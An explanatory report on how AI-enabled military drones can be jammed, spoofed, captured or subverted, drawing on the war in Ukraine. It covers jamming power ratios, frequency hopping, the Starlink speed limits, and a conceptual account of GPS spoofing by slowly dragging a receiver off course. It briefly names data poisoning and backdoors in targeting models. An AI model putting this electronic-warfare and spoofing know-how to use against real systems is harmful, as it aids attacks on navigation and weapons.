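# How military AI can be jammed, damaged, captured or turned against its owner

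## What does a military AI system depend on, and where can it be attacked?

Military AI means weapons, vehicles and command software that use machine learning, in which software is trained on examples instead of given hand-written rules, to navigate, recognise targets or advise decision-makers. Armies have built it into anti-tank missiles, pilotless aircraft, listening posts and digital maps for planning strikes. Much of the public evidence on how it performs against a capable enemy comes from the war in Ukraine, where both sides fly small attack drones that can steer themselves onto a target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS based on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers, reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it built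 nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that by October 2026 President Zelenskyy was warning that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as the following year.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes AI in general as only one component of a larger system. The same is true of military AI, so an attacker can target whichever component is weakest.

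### The parts

*Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) describes the layout of an ordinary civilian drone, most of which military drones share. A small computer called the flight controller reads the sensors and drives the motors. The sensors include gyroscopes, a barometer, a camera and a satellite navigation receiver, which uses GPS or similar systems to find position and time. A radio link carries commands from the operator's ground station to the drone and sends video back.

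Military AI adds a trained model and a processor to run it. In Ukraine the two often come as a separate module, smaller than a bar of soap, that a manufacturer fits to whatever airframe it has. CSIS found that one module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs about $50 to $100, including the camera.

The rest of the system sits well behind the drone. Remote data centres train the models and sift incoming footage. Command software such as Delta, Ukraine's shared battlefield map, combines drone video, satellite images, sound recordings and intercepted messages into one picture. Engineers and volunteers label images, train models on them, test the results and send out updates. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a typical strike by a single small drone still takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming readouts, an engineer who prepares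 the explosive and a commander who decides whether to strike.

### One drone, from launch to target

In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry explained how its "middle strike" drones hit depots and supply routes up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) reports the explanation, which gives this section a useful order to follow.

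Before launch, planning software uses intelligence on Russian radars, air defences and jammers to pick the route with the least exposure. At this stage, the drone needs good data and a working command network. If the map of jammers is out of date, the software will pick a bad route, however well it is designed.

A human operator then flies the drone towards the target area. On the way, the drone needs a radio link and a way to determine its position. Both are vulnerable to electronic warfare, the use of radio energy to detect, block or deceive an opponent's electronics. Jamming drowns out the wanted signal with stronger noise, while spoofing feeds the receiver a false signal that it accepts as genuine. Some shorter-range drones have a crude remedy for a jammed link. With the VGI-9 targeting system, for example, a pilot who sees the signal quality falling on the screen can switch on a "cruise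 control" that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has left the jammed zone.

Once the middle-strike drone reaches its assigned grid square, the onboard computer takes over. The drone no longer needs a satellite signal, because the computer works out its position by comparing the roads, rivers and contours under the camera with satellite imagery that the crew loaded beforehand. This method depends on a working camera, a view of the ground, and imagery that still matches the terrain.

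Next, the recognition model searches the video for military equipment and puts a tracking marker on what it finds. The drone then dives at the target while software corrects its controls. UNITED24 Media says this terminal phase covers the last several hundred metres. The drone has in effect stored an image of its target and can keep tracking it even when the target moves, which is how the Institute for the Study of War defines machine vision. The attack will continue even if the radio link has failed by this point. An opponent can still interfere with the camera's view, the electronics and the airframe.

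This is the ministry's own description of a flight on which everything works. The ministry also says the software can tell real vehicles from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, but CSIS lists decoys among the main things that still confuse both algorithms and human operators.

### Who chooses the target

Under remote control, a person flies the weapon and picks the target from its video, and losing the link usually ends the mission. With terminal guidance, a person flies the weapon to the target area and onboard software controls the last part of the approach. Once someone activates it, a fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition closely follows US policy in Directive 3000.09, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises. The directive also has categories for human-supervised weapons, whose operators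 can watch an attack and halt it, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a human has selected.

Terminal guidance is hard to place in this scheme because the term describes who steers the weapon, not who chose the target. If a pilot locks the weapon onto a truck on the screen, a human has chosen the target and the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the software finds the truck by itself in the last kilometre, the weapon meets the directive's definition of an autonomous one, even though a human flew it nearly all the way. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs that are both called "last mile" autonomy. Some weapons make the final choice within limits that people set in advance, and others become autonomous only when the link fails. According to Just Security, people routinely confuse the official categories, and the reporting from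 Ukraine supports this.

Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a Norwegian report from June, says that pilots still fly the drones by hand, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last part of the flight. *Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest, but a few pages later it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". An analyst quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* says that the Hornet, a drone that Ukraine flies, selects its own target even without a connection. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an interview on a Ukrainian news site, reports that a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, killing three people, and that analysis of the wreckage showed the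 drone had chosen the target itself.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. End-to-end autonomy is a high bar: the machine plans its own route, finds its way, identifies a target and decides how to strike. The directive asks only whether it selects and attacks. A drone can fail the first test and pass the second, and if the reports on the Hornet and the Molniya are right, some already do. (Some caution is in order with the Molniya. Wreckage can show that the software was able to choose, but it is harder to show from wreckage that it did so on that particular flight.)

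### How a trained model recognises a tank

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. A missile that turns towards the strongest heat source follows an instruction that someone can read, check and argue about. Nobody can write such a rule for recognising a tank, because tanks appear at every angle, in mud and snow, and partly hidden by hedges.

Developers collect thousands of images, label what is in each, and use them to train a model, which is a long series of calculations with many adjustable numbers. Whenever the model's output is wrong, the training program adjusts those numbers slightly to bring the output closer to the correct label. The final numbers are called the model weights. An inspector could not look through them and find a rule about tracks or turrets. In flight, the system applies the weights to each video frame in three steps: detection (something is there), classification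 (it is probably a truck) and tracking (it has moved left).

An unfamiliar object causes trouble at the classification step. In a simple design, the model computes a raw score for every category it has been given, then converts the scores into shares that add up to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If the only categories are tank, truck and car, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67, 24 and 9 percent. A combine harvester fits none of these categories, but the shares must still add up to one, so the model may well report a tank at 67 percent. Designers can add a "none of these" category or ignore low scores. This helps, but the examples for "none of these" are also limited to what the designers thought of. Eckersley (2018) described the general problem in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation: such systems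 fail to detect when an input is unfamiliar, and they estimate their own certainty badly.

Models have improved enormously since 2018, but they still depend on their training data, as Ukraine's experience shows. In 2022 a team of volunteers, which later became part of the defence ministry's Delta project, trained models on footage from fixed roadside cameras to spot Russian columns. Then the Russians withdrew from the north, the columns stopped driving down highways, and the footage started coming from drones, with new angles, resolutions and object sizes. The old models lost much of their use, even though no enemy had attacked them. The team later built a separate set of test images with tanks in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. CSIS reports that developers now retrain constantly as the other side changes its disguises.

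A buyer can learn little about a weapon's recognition software from the amount of data used to train it. The makers of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, trained its software on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that these would make less than ten hours of film, which sounds like little for a weapon that kills the people inside a vehicle. But ten hours of film is mostly near-duplicates, and 800,000 well-chosen stills need not be. The missile's performance depends on whether the frames include the tank it will actually meet, and no test can cover every possible tank. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) lists this among the ways in which buying AI differs from buying conventional software, because many AI systems are probabilistic, depend on data and are hard to evaluate exhaustively.

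### Five kinds of attack

Militaries noticed early that these dependencies give an opponent more to attack. The first version of Directive 3000.09, in 2012, listed degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. By early 2019, US officials were discussing these weaknesses as an opportunity to attack enemy systems. "We are attacking the autonomy, not just the platform," Mike Kramer of the Pentagon's Joint Improvised-Threat Defeat Organization told a conference that Breaking Defense covered in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*. Another speaker compared AI to a tower of blocks, with planning resting on models, models on data and data on computing power, so that disturbing any layer brings down the whole. That comparison is too strong for a drone in flight, which already has its model on board and could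 still hit its target if the servers that trained the model were destroyed.

It is more useful to sort attacks by what they do to the system:

- Deny: cut off something it needs, such as a signal or a view.
- Deceive: leave it working as built, but feed it something false.
- Damage: break it, or burn out its electronics.
- Capture: take it, or a copy of what is in it, intact.
- Subvert: change the system itself so that it behaves as the attacker wants.

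Deception is easy to confuse with subversion, which makes the model itself faulty. A plywood tank can deceive a sound model, but the next model may recognise it as a decoy. Subversion leaves a fault in the model on every flight. An attacker can cause this by data poisoning, which means corrupting the training data, or by inserting a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

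| Part | Deny | Deceive | Damage | Capture | Subvert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Smoke, glare | Decoys, altered paint | Gunfire, lasers | Study of what the camera can see | Tampered components |
| Satellite navigation | Jamming | Spoofing | Burnt-out receiver | Study of the receiver | Tampered receiver software |
| Radio link | Jamming | Forged commands | Strikes on antennas and relays | Stolen keys and radio settings | Hijacked ground station |
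| Onboard computer | Loss of power | False sensor data | Microwaves, electromagnetic pulse | Copied chips and files | Malicious code |
| Model | Loss of its input | Inputs altered so that it misreads them | Lost with the computer | Copied weights | Backdoor |
| Data centre and command software | Cut power or network | False reports | Missiles, sabotage | Stolen data | Intrusion |
| Training and updates | Blocked updates | Staged scenes in front of cameras | Destroyed servers | Stolen training images | Data poisoning, tampered updates |
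| Human operators | Lost video | False picture on the screen | Strikes on the crew | Captured crews and equipment | Recruited insiders |

Few attackers can reach everything in the table. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) sorts attackers by their access. Someone on the scene can alter objects, lighting or sound. A supplier has access to the datasets and software that go into the model, and an insider can change training labels or internal tools. Most armies can therefore use jamming and decoys easily against most enemies, but would find it much harder to poison the training data.

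Distant attacks, however, can affect many systems at once. Shooting down a drone removes only that drone, but a flaw in something that many drones share can make them fail together, which is called a common-mode failure. Eckersley warned that whoever can seize one drone through its software may be able to seize all of them. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, describes the same risk wherever many operators rely on one model, library or update channel. Zvook, Ukraine's network of acoustic sensors, uses such a channel in its ordinary work. When a new type of drone appears, the team spends about a week collecting its sound, retrains the model and upgrades every station remotely. An air-defence network should be able to do this, but an attacker who took over the update channel could also reach every station.

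### The trade between links and onboard intelligence

*Defining Autonomy* calls the link to the operator the one critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share. Without it, most of them crash or drift off course. Moving the intelligence on board seems to work as a remedy. People interviewed by CSIS estimated that about 10 to 20 percent of strikes succeed without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. Those estimates come from users and sellers, and skilled pilots already managed 30 to 50 percent by hand, so the gain for a good crew is smaller, though still large enough to explain why both armies want the technology.

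Putting AI on board a drone also gives the enemy more to recover when it crashes. A remotely piloted drone gives away a frame, some motors and a radio. Russia's V2U carries a 100-gigabyte drive and a laser range finder so that it can follow the terrain when jamming blocks satellite navigation, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*. Anyone who recovers one intact can examine the storage and sensors, along with any maps and software that the makers failed to protect. Ukrainian firms encrypt their onboard software for this reason, and the VGI-9 requires a PIN code to activate its targeting.

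A drone that loses its link to the pilot also depends more on its sensors. A pilot watching the video can decide that a "tank" is a painted sheet and pull away, but without the link, nobody can correct the model if it misreads the camera image. Russian crews have started painting vehicles in zebra stripes, apparently to exploit this.

A drone can hold autonomy in reserve, so that a human decides while the link works and software takes over when it fails. This keeps the human in control for longer than full autonomy would. But the drone must carry the processor, maps and model on every flight, even when it does not need them, so anyone who captures it gains just as much as from a fully autonomous drone. An opponent who would rather face the software than the pilot can also force the switch by jamming the link.

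## Can jamming stop an AI-enabled weapon?

Jamming can stop an AI-enabled weapon if it breaks the radio link before the onboard software has a target. Once the software is tracking something, jamming the link achieves much less. A defender therefore wants to break the link while the weapon is as far away as possible. The distance at which this works depends on how strong the jamming signal and the link's own signal are when they reach the receiver.

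### Power at the receiver

A piloted drone's link has two receivers, one on the drone for the pilot's commands and one on the pilot's console for the video. Each can pick out its signal only while that signal is stronger than the background noise by some margin, and a jammer raises the noise. Jamming either receiver is enough to neutralise the drone, as Maksym Teftul of the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Industries explains in Shyrokun's *Штучний інтелект та "автопілот"* (2026), an article for the news agency RBC-Ukraine.

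Radio power spreads out as it travels. In open air it falls with the square of the distance, so the ratio of jamming to signal at the drone is:

J/S = (jammer power ÷ operator power) × (operator's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

Suppose the operator and the jammer have identical transmitters, with the operator 5 kilometres from the drone and the jammer 500 metres from it. If signal power falls with the square of distance, the jamming arrives 100 times stronger than the commands, because the jammer is ten times closer. This is a difference of 20 decibels (dB), since every 10 dB is a factor of ten. Close to the ground, reflections partly cancel the signal, and its power can fall at a rate closer to the fourth power of distance. At the fourth power, the jamming would arrive 10,000 times stronger than the commands, a difference of 40 dB.

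The video is harder to jam from the target's end because the pilot has the receiver. If the drone in this example is flying straight at the jammer, the drone is 5 kilometres from the pilot and the jammer is 5.5 kilometres away. With equal transmitters, the jamming signal reaches the pilot at 83 percent of the video signal's strength. The jammer therefore has to transmit with more power, and Teftul puts the output of such jammers at 50 watts or more, far above what the pilot or the drone transmits.

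The portable jammers that Russian units place around valuable equipment protect a radius of only about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. In theory, a 50-watt jammer 35 kilometres from a drone could match the strength of commands from a 1-watt operator 5 kilometres from it. Hills and buildings explain some of the gap, and the design of the radio link can explain the rest. Russia also has much larger, generator-powered systems that disrupt wide areas.

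### How a link resists

An operator can use a directional antenna, which concentrates power towards the drone instead of sending it in all directions. The drone can carry one too, facing backwards, so that it receives the operator's signal strongly and a signal from a jammer ahead of it weakly.

In frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver change channel many times a second, in a secret order that they share. A jammer that cannot follow has to cover every channel at once, which leaves little power for each. A related technique, direct-sequence spread spectrum, uses a code to spread each piece of the message across a wider band than it needs. A receiver with the code can add the pieces back together, while the jamming, which does not follow the code, stays scattered.

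The table shows how quickly these measures add up. Apart from Teftul's 50 watts, the numbers are illustrative. The operator is always 5 kilometres from the drone.

| Each row adds to the one above | Distance at which the jamming matches the commands |
|---|---|
| Jammer and operator both transmit 1 watt | 5 km |
| Jammer transmits 50 watts | 35 km |
| Operator's antenna concentrates power tenfold | 11 km |
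| Link hops across 100 channels and the jammer must cover them all | 1.1 km |
| Spreading within each channel gives another tenfold gain | 350 m |

Against a drone with anti-jamming measures, a jammer with fifty times the operator's transmitting power can protect little more than the vehicle it sits on. A drone without those measures is highly vulnerable. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, and the drone used fixed frequencies. In 2022, Russian jamming cut the X2's range and broke its connections, and Skydio told CSIS that its reputation among Ukrainian forces suffered.

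Another American firm, Shield AI, had more success in 2024 with the V-BAT, a larger reconnaissance drone whose radio hopped between frequencies and used more power. It flew at a test range with seven powerful jammers running at once. On a later flight, Ukrainian forces sent it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a Russian air-defence battery and relayed the coordinates for a rocket strike. This was a demonstration, and the maker's engineers were present. The aircraft also carried software that works out its position without satellites, so it is unclear how much the radio contributed to the result.

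The gains in the table also assume that the jammer broadcasts plain noise. In Laichter and Moroziuk's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret describes a better method, which is to broadcast interference that resembles the enemy's signal. He compares it to drowning out an Eminem song by playing another rapper at the same speed instead of using a bigger loudspeaker. The receiver has more trouble separating similar interference from the signal, so the jammer needs less power. Militaries therefore keep searching for unfamiliar signals and new countermeasures, and the analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary."

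Since 2024 both armies have also flown drones controlled through a hair-thin glass fibre that unwinds behind them. The fibre carries commands and video as light, so there is no radio link to jam. The pilot keeps a clear picture until impact, even when the drone is behind a hill, and can still call off the attack. But the spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range, often to 10 to 20 kilometres. Fibre therefore suits small attack drones at the front but not weapons that fly hundreds of kilometres. A long-range drone that has to survive jamming needs either a radio link that is harder to jam or more intelligence on board.

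### What a drone does when the link fails

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone will do without a signal. Shyrokun reports that drones may fly back to base, land, hover or fall, depending on their program. Others keep flying, such as those with "cruise control", which hold their course through a jammed zone.

Whatever the program, an opponent can study it and use it. Secret's unit met drones that turned back towards the last place where they had a stable signal. "We start jamming it, and it turns back," he told Laichter and Moroziuk. When the unit stopped jamming, the drone came forward again, so by switching the interference on and off, the soldiers could keep it in one place until it ran out of fuel. For a time they also exploited a command that told drones to reconnect to their operator. The drones disconnected, failed to reconnect and fell to the ground. (That trick is spoofing,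 though of the command link and not of satellite navigation.)

A jammer can be useful without bringing anything down. Secret's maps of Russian flight paths before and after his unit set up its equipment show the drones starting to avoid the position. Detours use fuel, which shortens the drones' effective range. But Ukrainian jamming also frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones, Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi told CSIS when he commanded Ukraine's drone forces.

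### Finishing the attack on board

Terminal guidance is designed for the last stretch of a drone's flight, where the jammer is strongest and the operator's signal is weakest. In the version by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot finds a truck on the video and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm then follows the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the outline as the truck moves. The Institute for the Study of War's June 2025 assessment, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, lists target locking and terminal guidance among the specific, predictable tasks that machine learning can perform without much processing power or memory.

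A drone that can follow a locked target on its own can beat a jammer if the pilot locks on before the drone enters the jammed area. CSIS reports that the range at which drones can recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. A portable jammer reaches about 300 metres, so pilots with the shorter range had to lock on at the very edge of the jammed area. At 1 kilometre, they can lock on well before the drone gets there. The drone then crosses the jammed 300 metres without the pilot, which takes about 11 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour.

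The best-known example is Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, when Ukraine hid drones in lorries and drove them close to Russian air bases. Babych (2026) writes in *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, a Ukrainian summary of Business Insider reporting, that after losing their signal the drones continued along programmed routes and hit their assigned targets automatically. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment and a former operator, says many current Ukrainian drones can finish an attack on a target that the operator has marked. One is the Hornet, which connects to its pilot through a Starlink satellite terminal and can lose the connection in a steep dive even without jamming. Zhluktenko says the operator still makes the final choice of target, but the analyst in the Modern Ghana article says the Hornet can select its own. They could both be right if they are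 describing different software versions, or if one is describing what the drone can do and the other what crews allow.

Jamming still has some effect after a drone has locked onto its target. With the VGI-9 targeting system, a pilot who is still connected can nudge the drone towards the weakest part of a tank during the final dive. If jamming cuts the connection, the drone will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily in a spot that would destroy it. Operators told CSIS to expect a "reasonable impact radius".

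### Hit rates, and who counted them

The most widely quoted figures are still those in Kateryna Bondar's CSIS study, which puts the rate at which drones successfully engage their targets at 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. These are estimates by users and sellers, not trial results, although several of the people Bondar interviewed agreed on them.

It is also unclear whether the higher figure is a share of all launches or only of attacks in which the pilot locked on. A drone must get far enough for the pilot to lock on before it can hit. For 75 percent of launches to succeed, even with perfect terminal guidance, at least 75 percent must reach that point under a pilot's control, despite long-range jammers, hills and the pilot's own mistakes. This is possible where the jamming is mostly in small areas around the targets, but difficult elsewhere. The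 people Bondar spoke to may have been counting only attacks in which the pilot did lock on, in which case the success rate per launch is lower.

CSIS also reports that a target which used to take eight or nine drones now takes one or two. This may be the same evidence in another form, since one hit takes about eight drones on average at a 12 percent success rate and about 1.3 at 75 percent.

Jamming is only one reason for the low success rate of ordinary drones. Bondar's interviewees also blamed terrain, moving targets and lack of skill. The signal can take two or three seconds to travel between drone and pilot, and in that time a truck at 64 kilometres an hour moves roughly 35 to 55 metres. Terminal guidance removes that delay whether or not anyone is jamming. So some of the improvement it brings comes from making up for bad video and inexperienced pilots. Skilled pilots already succeed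 30 to 50 percent of the time, so by the same figures terminal guidance would multiply their success rate by 1.4 to 2.7, instead of the three to four times that CSIS gives for drones in general.

Breaking Defense's *Air Warfare* (2025) extended the estimate to calculate "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which seems far too high. Bondar thought that Ukraine wanted at least half the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, up from 0.5 percent. If half of a fleet hits 75 percent of the time and the other half 15 percent, the average hit rate is 45 percent, three times the old rate. A twelve-fold increase would also require a fleet four times larger.

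A drone that keeps steering after its link fails must still do better near a jammer than one that does not, and Ukraine keeps buying such drones. But the "three to four times" figure is an informed guess about average crews, not a test result.

### Kyiv's two domes

In the cases so far, a human usually chose the target before the link failed. Russia's drone attacks on Kyiv show what can happen when nobody has chosen one. The drones are Shaheds, a long-range Iranian design. Some navigate by satellite, and others carry a radio modem that lets an operator in Russia look for targets and steer.

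The radio version uses a mesh network, in which each drone can relay messages for the others, so data can take another route if one fails. A jammer may therefore have to overpower a signal from another drone a few kilometres away, rather than from a distant transmitter in Russia, and it has to be correspondingly close. That is probably why the defence of Kyiv took so much equipment. Safronov (2026), in *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications*, reports that Ukraine installed antennas at hundreds of locations across the city within a few weeks. According to Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises President Zelenskyy, the operation forced Russia to pause, upgrade its drones and look for other technical solutions.

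With the earlier jamming of satellite navigation, this gave Kyiv two electronic "domes". Twenty-nine jet-powered drones then attacked the city and its suburbs on 2 December 2026. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports nine people dead, 47 injured and damage to four apartment buildings, the National Opera House, the German Embassy and other places. Beskrestnov said the domes had stopped the drones from using satellites or radio, so they were now attacking on their own guidance. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes him as saying Russia was shelling the city "practically 'at random'".

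If he is right, the domes worked and the drones still got through. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from one official, who writes "we" when he describes the domes. Neither NV nor UNITED24 Media reports how many of the 29 drones reached the city under their own guidance, or how many were shot down by air defences. Scattered damage is also weak evidence of how a drone selected its target, since drones that are shot down can cause damage where they fall, and Russia may not have been aiming at anything more precise than the city centre.

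It is also uncertain how much AI was involved. Beskrestnov says that a Shahed that loses remote guidance normally searches for a target until its fuel runs out, but that Russia used a different program in this attack. NV describes drones relying on autonomous guidance and target acquisition, while Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv*, reports Beskrestnov as saying that the drones strike wherever they are. A drone needs recognition software to pick out a building with its camera, even if it does so badly, but it needs no AI to dive at whatever is below when it loses guidance.

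Either way, the domes seem to have reduced the attackers' accuracy, but how much that helps depends on what the defender is protecting. A tank crew survives if jamming makes a drone miss by 50 metres, but a drone that misses a power station in Kyiv may hit a block of flats. Beskrestnov himself stresses that electronic warfare cannot bring down a Shahed or direct it to a particular area. To shoot Shaheds down, Ukraine needs interceptors and missiles, and it imports the effective missiles.

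The loss of accuracy may not last. Russia is adding optical navigation and inertial navigation, which tracks the drone's own movements, according to InternetUA's *Нові технології російських дронів* (2026). Beskrestnov says both are still imperfect. A better version could perform like Ukraine's long-range drones, which cross a 60-kilometre belt of Russian electronic warfare by matching the view below to stored maps, and whose route plans often have more than 1,000 waypoints, CSIS reports. In early 2025, a human still steered the most successful of these drones, the Lyutyi, for most of the final approach. A Shahed that navigated as well and could identify the building it was meant to hit would make both domes almost irrelevant.

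### When the network's owner cuts the link

Ukraine's drones also depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Starlink resists jamming well because the terminal points a narrow beam at the sky, while a jammer on the ground is usually off to one side. But SpaceX can cut the connection without jamming it, and no antenna or frequency-hopping pattern can prevent that.

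Reliance on Starlink has been a worry since 2022, when Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on coverage near Crimea for an attack by sea drones. The network can also fail by accident. In July 2025 a software fault took it down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Ukrainian units along the front lost service. Ukraine has never had Starlink service over Russian territory. Zelenskyy said in August 2026 that Kyiv had sought American approval, and more than $1 billion in funding, to use it there for defence, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*.

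Russia was the first to suffer from deliberate limits on Starlink in 2026. Its units had also been using Starlink terminals, although SpaceX did not intend them to. In late 2025 Russia's Rubikon drone unit set up a system for attacking moving vehicles with drones that sent back video. It targeted the road between Pokrovsk and Dnipro, Ukraine's main supply route in western Donbas. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) describes the speed limits introduced in early 2026 as a response to such strikes. Ordinary terminals now lost their connection at average speeds above 70 kilometres an hour, which disabled those on fast drones but had little effect on those in dugouts. Ukraine's military terminals kept working because their accounts on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, were exempt from the limit. By 6 February only the Ukrainians could use Starlink at the front,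 according to Il Post's *L'esercito russo non ha più Starlink* (2026).

The same kind of limit then hit Ukraine, whose exempt terminals began to drop out too on the night of 14 October. Units reported different thresholds, from 72 to 161 kilometres an hour, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Meduza describes a limit that started at 160, fell to between 60 and 80 the next day and then rose again. Commanders reported lost drones and disrupted missions, according to Blann and Morton's *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026). Ravid's *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (2026) reports that the limits also hampered the drones Ukraine uses to intercept Russian attack drones. An interceptor usually has to fly faster than its target, so a speed cap affects it more than most drones.

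Full service returned on 24 October, when Ukraine's defence ministry recorded stable connections above 400 kilometres an hour. Zoria (2026) reports in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* that the speed cap of 161 kilometres an hour was back by 12 November.

Accounts of who ordered the October limits conflict. Reuters' sources pointed to the White House. Trump denied making the decision, and the secretaries of state and defence denied that the administration was behind it. Musk first said that the US government decides such things, then wrote that SpaceX had simply enforced its terms and closed a gap that Ukrainian troops were using for drone strikes, according to Zoria's *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (2026). The answer makes little practical difference to a drone crew. A jammer affects the drones near it, and a crew can fly around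 it or change frequency. The limits reached terminals across the whole combat zone in one night, without warning, and crews could only switch to other systems.

Onboard guidance only partly removes this dependence on a connection. A Hornet that has locked on to its target can finish its dive without Starlink, but its pilot needs a connection to find the target.

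## Can false navigation signals send it astray?

False signals can send a drone astray if it relies on satellites to find its position, and they have probably done so many times over Ukraine. Steering it to a place the attacker chooses is much harder, and there is little public evidence that anyone can do that reliably in war.

### Why the signals are easy to overpower

GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres above the Earth. Each one aims its signal at the Earth, which makes the signal about as strong there as one from a 500-watt transmitter that radiates evenly in all directions. When the signal arrives, it is weaker than the background noise in the receiver. The receiver can still detect it because each satellite repeats a known code, as a spread-spectrum radio link does.

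A transmitter on a nearby hill has an enormous advantage. By the same square-of-distance rule that governs the jamming of a radio link, the signal from a 1-watt transmitter 10 kilometres away reaches a drone about 8,000 times stronger than a satellite's. (The real advantage is smaller, because the drone's navigation antenna faces the sky and picks up less from below.)

The simplest use of this advantage is jamming, which leaves the receiver with no position. Laichter and Moroziuk visited a jammer near the Belarusian border, the Oktava, which disrupts the navigation of drones heading for Kyiv while the air force shoots at them. But the code protects the receiver from most plain noise, so a jamming signal may need to be hundreds or thousands of times stronger than the satellite's. A forged signal that uses the right code needs to be only slightly stronger. Civilian codes are public, so anyone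 with the skill can forge civilian signals.

### How a receiver finds its position

Each satellite broadcasts its location and the exact time the signal left. The receiver records when the signal arrives. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so the delay gives the distance to the satellite.

Three distances would be enough to fix a position if the receiver had a perfect clock. It has a cheap one, and a clock error of a millionth of a second adds 300 metres to every distance. For each satellite, then:

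measured distance = true distance + speed of light × clock error

The receiver has four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs four satellites.

This calculation doesn't check where the signals came from. If a spoofer makes one signal arrive ten billionths of a second late, the receiver overestimates its distance from that satellite by 3 metres. If the spoofer delays all the signals equally, the receiver attributes the delay to an error in its clock and calculates the same position. To change the calculated position, the spoofer has to shift each signal by a different amount, in the pattern that a real movement would produce.

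Meaconing is a cruder attack, in which the attacker receives real satellite signals at one antenna and rebroadcasts them at higher power. The signals are consistent with each other, but a drone that accepts them will calculate the receiving antenna's position instead of its own and treat the extra travel time as a clock error. The attacker cannot easily choose a false path for the drone, but does not need to know the signals' code, so meaconing can also work on encrypted military signals.

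### Match, exceed, drift

*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes how a spoofer takes over a receiver without interrupting it. The spoofer first broadcasts copies of the satellite signals that line up with the real ones to within a few metres at the drone's antenna, but are too weak to affect the receiver. It raises their power until they are slightly stronger than the originals and the receiver starts to follow them. Then it slowly shifts the copies out of alignment with the real signals, and the receiver's calculated position shifts with them.

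The receiver has trouble detecting a takeover because it tracks only the sum of the true and false signals. *GNSS Spoofing Detection* plots this sum during a takeover. The sum is distorted while the signals overlap. Shepard and colleagues consider the takeover complete once the false signals have shifted by the equivalent of about 600 metres or are ten times stronger than the true ones.

Suppose a drone is flying north at 180 kilometres an hour and a spoofer adds a false eastward drift of 1 metre per second. The autopilot corrects for this as it would for a light crosswind, by steering west at 1 metre per second. The navigation software shows the drone exactly on course. After an hour the drone is 3.6 kilometres too far west, although its heading has changed by only about one degree.

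That is enough to miss any building, but a drone is unlikely to stay within range of one transmitter for an hour. If the drone flies 100 metres above flat country, a transmitter on the ground loses line of sight to it at about 40 kilometres. The drone crosses the transmitter's whole coverage area in less than half an hour. A defender therefore needs a chain of transmitters or a faster drift. A drift of 10 metres per second produces the same error in six minutes, but the receiver's readings are then more likely to conflict with those from the drone's other sensors.

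The spoofer also has to know the drone's position to within a few metres, or the copies will not line up with the real signals. A less precise method is to jam the receiver until it loses the satellites, then send it strong false signals while it is searching. This leaves obvious traces, but they help the drone detect the attack only if its designers wrote software to look for them.

### The White Sands test

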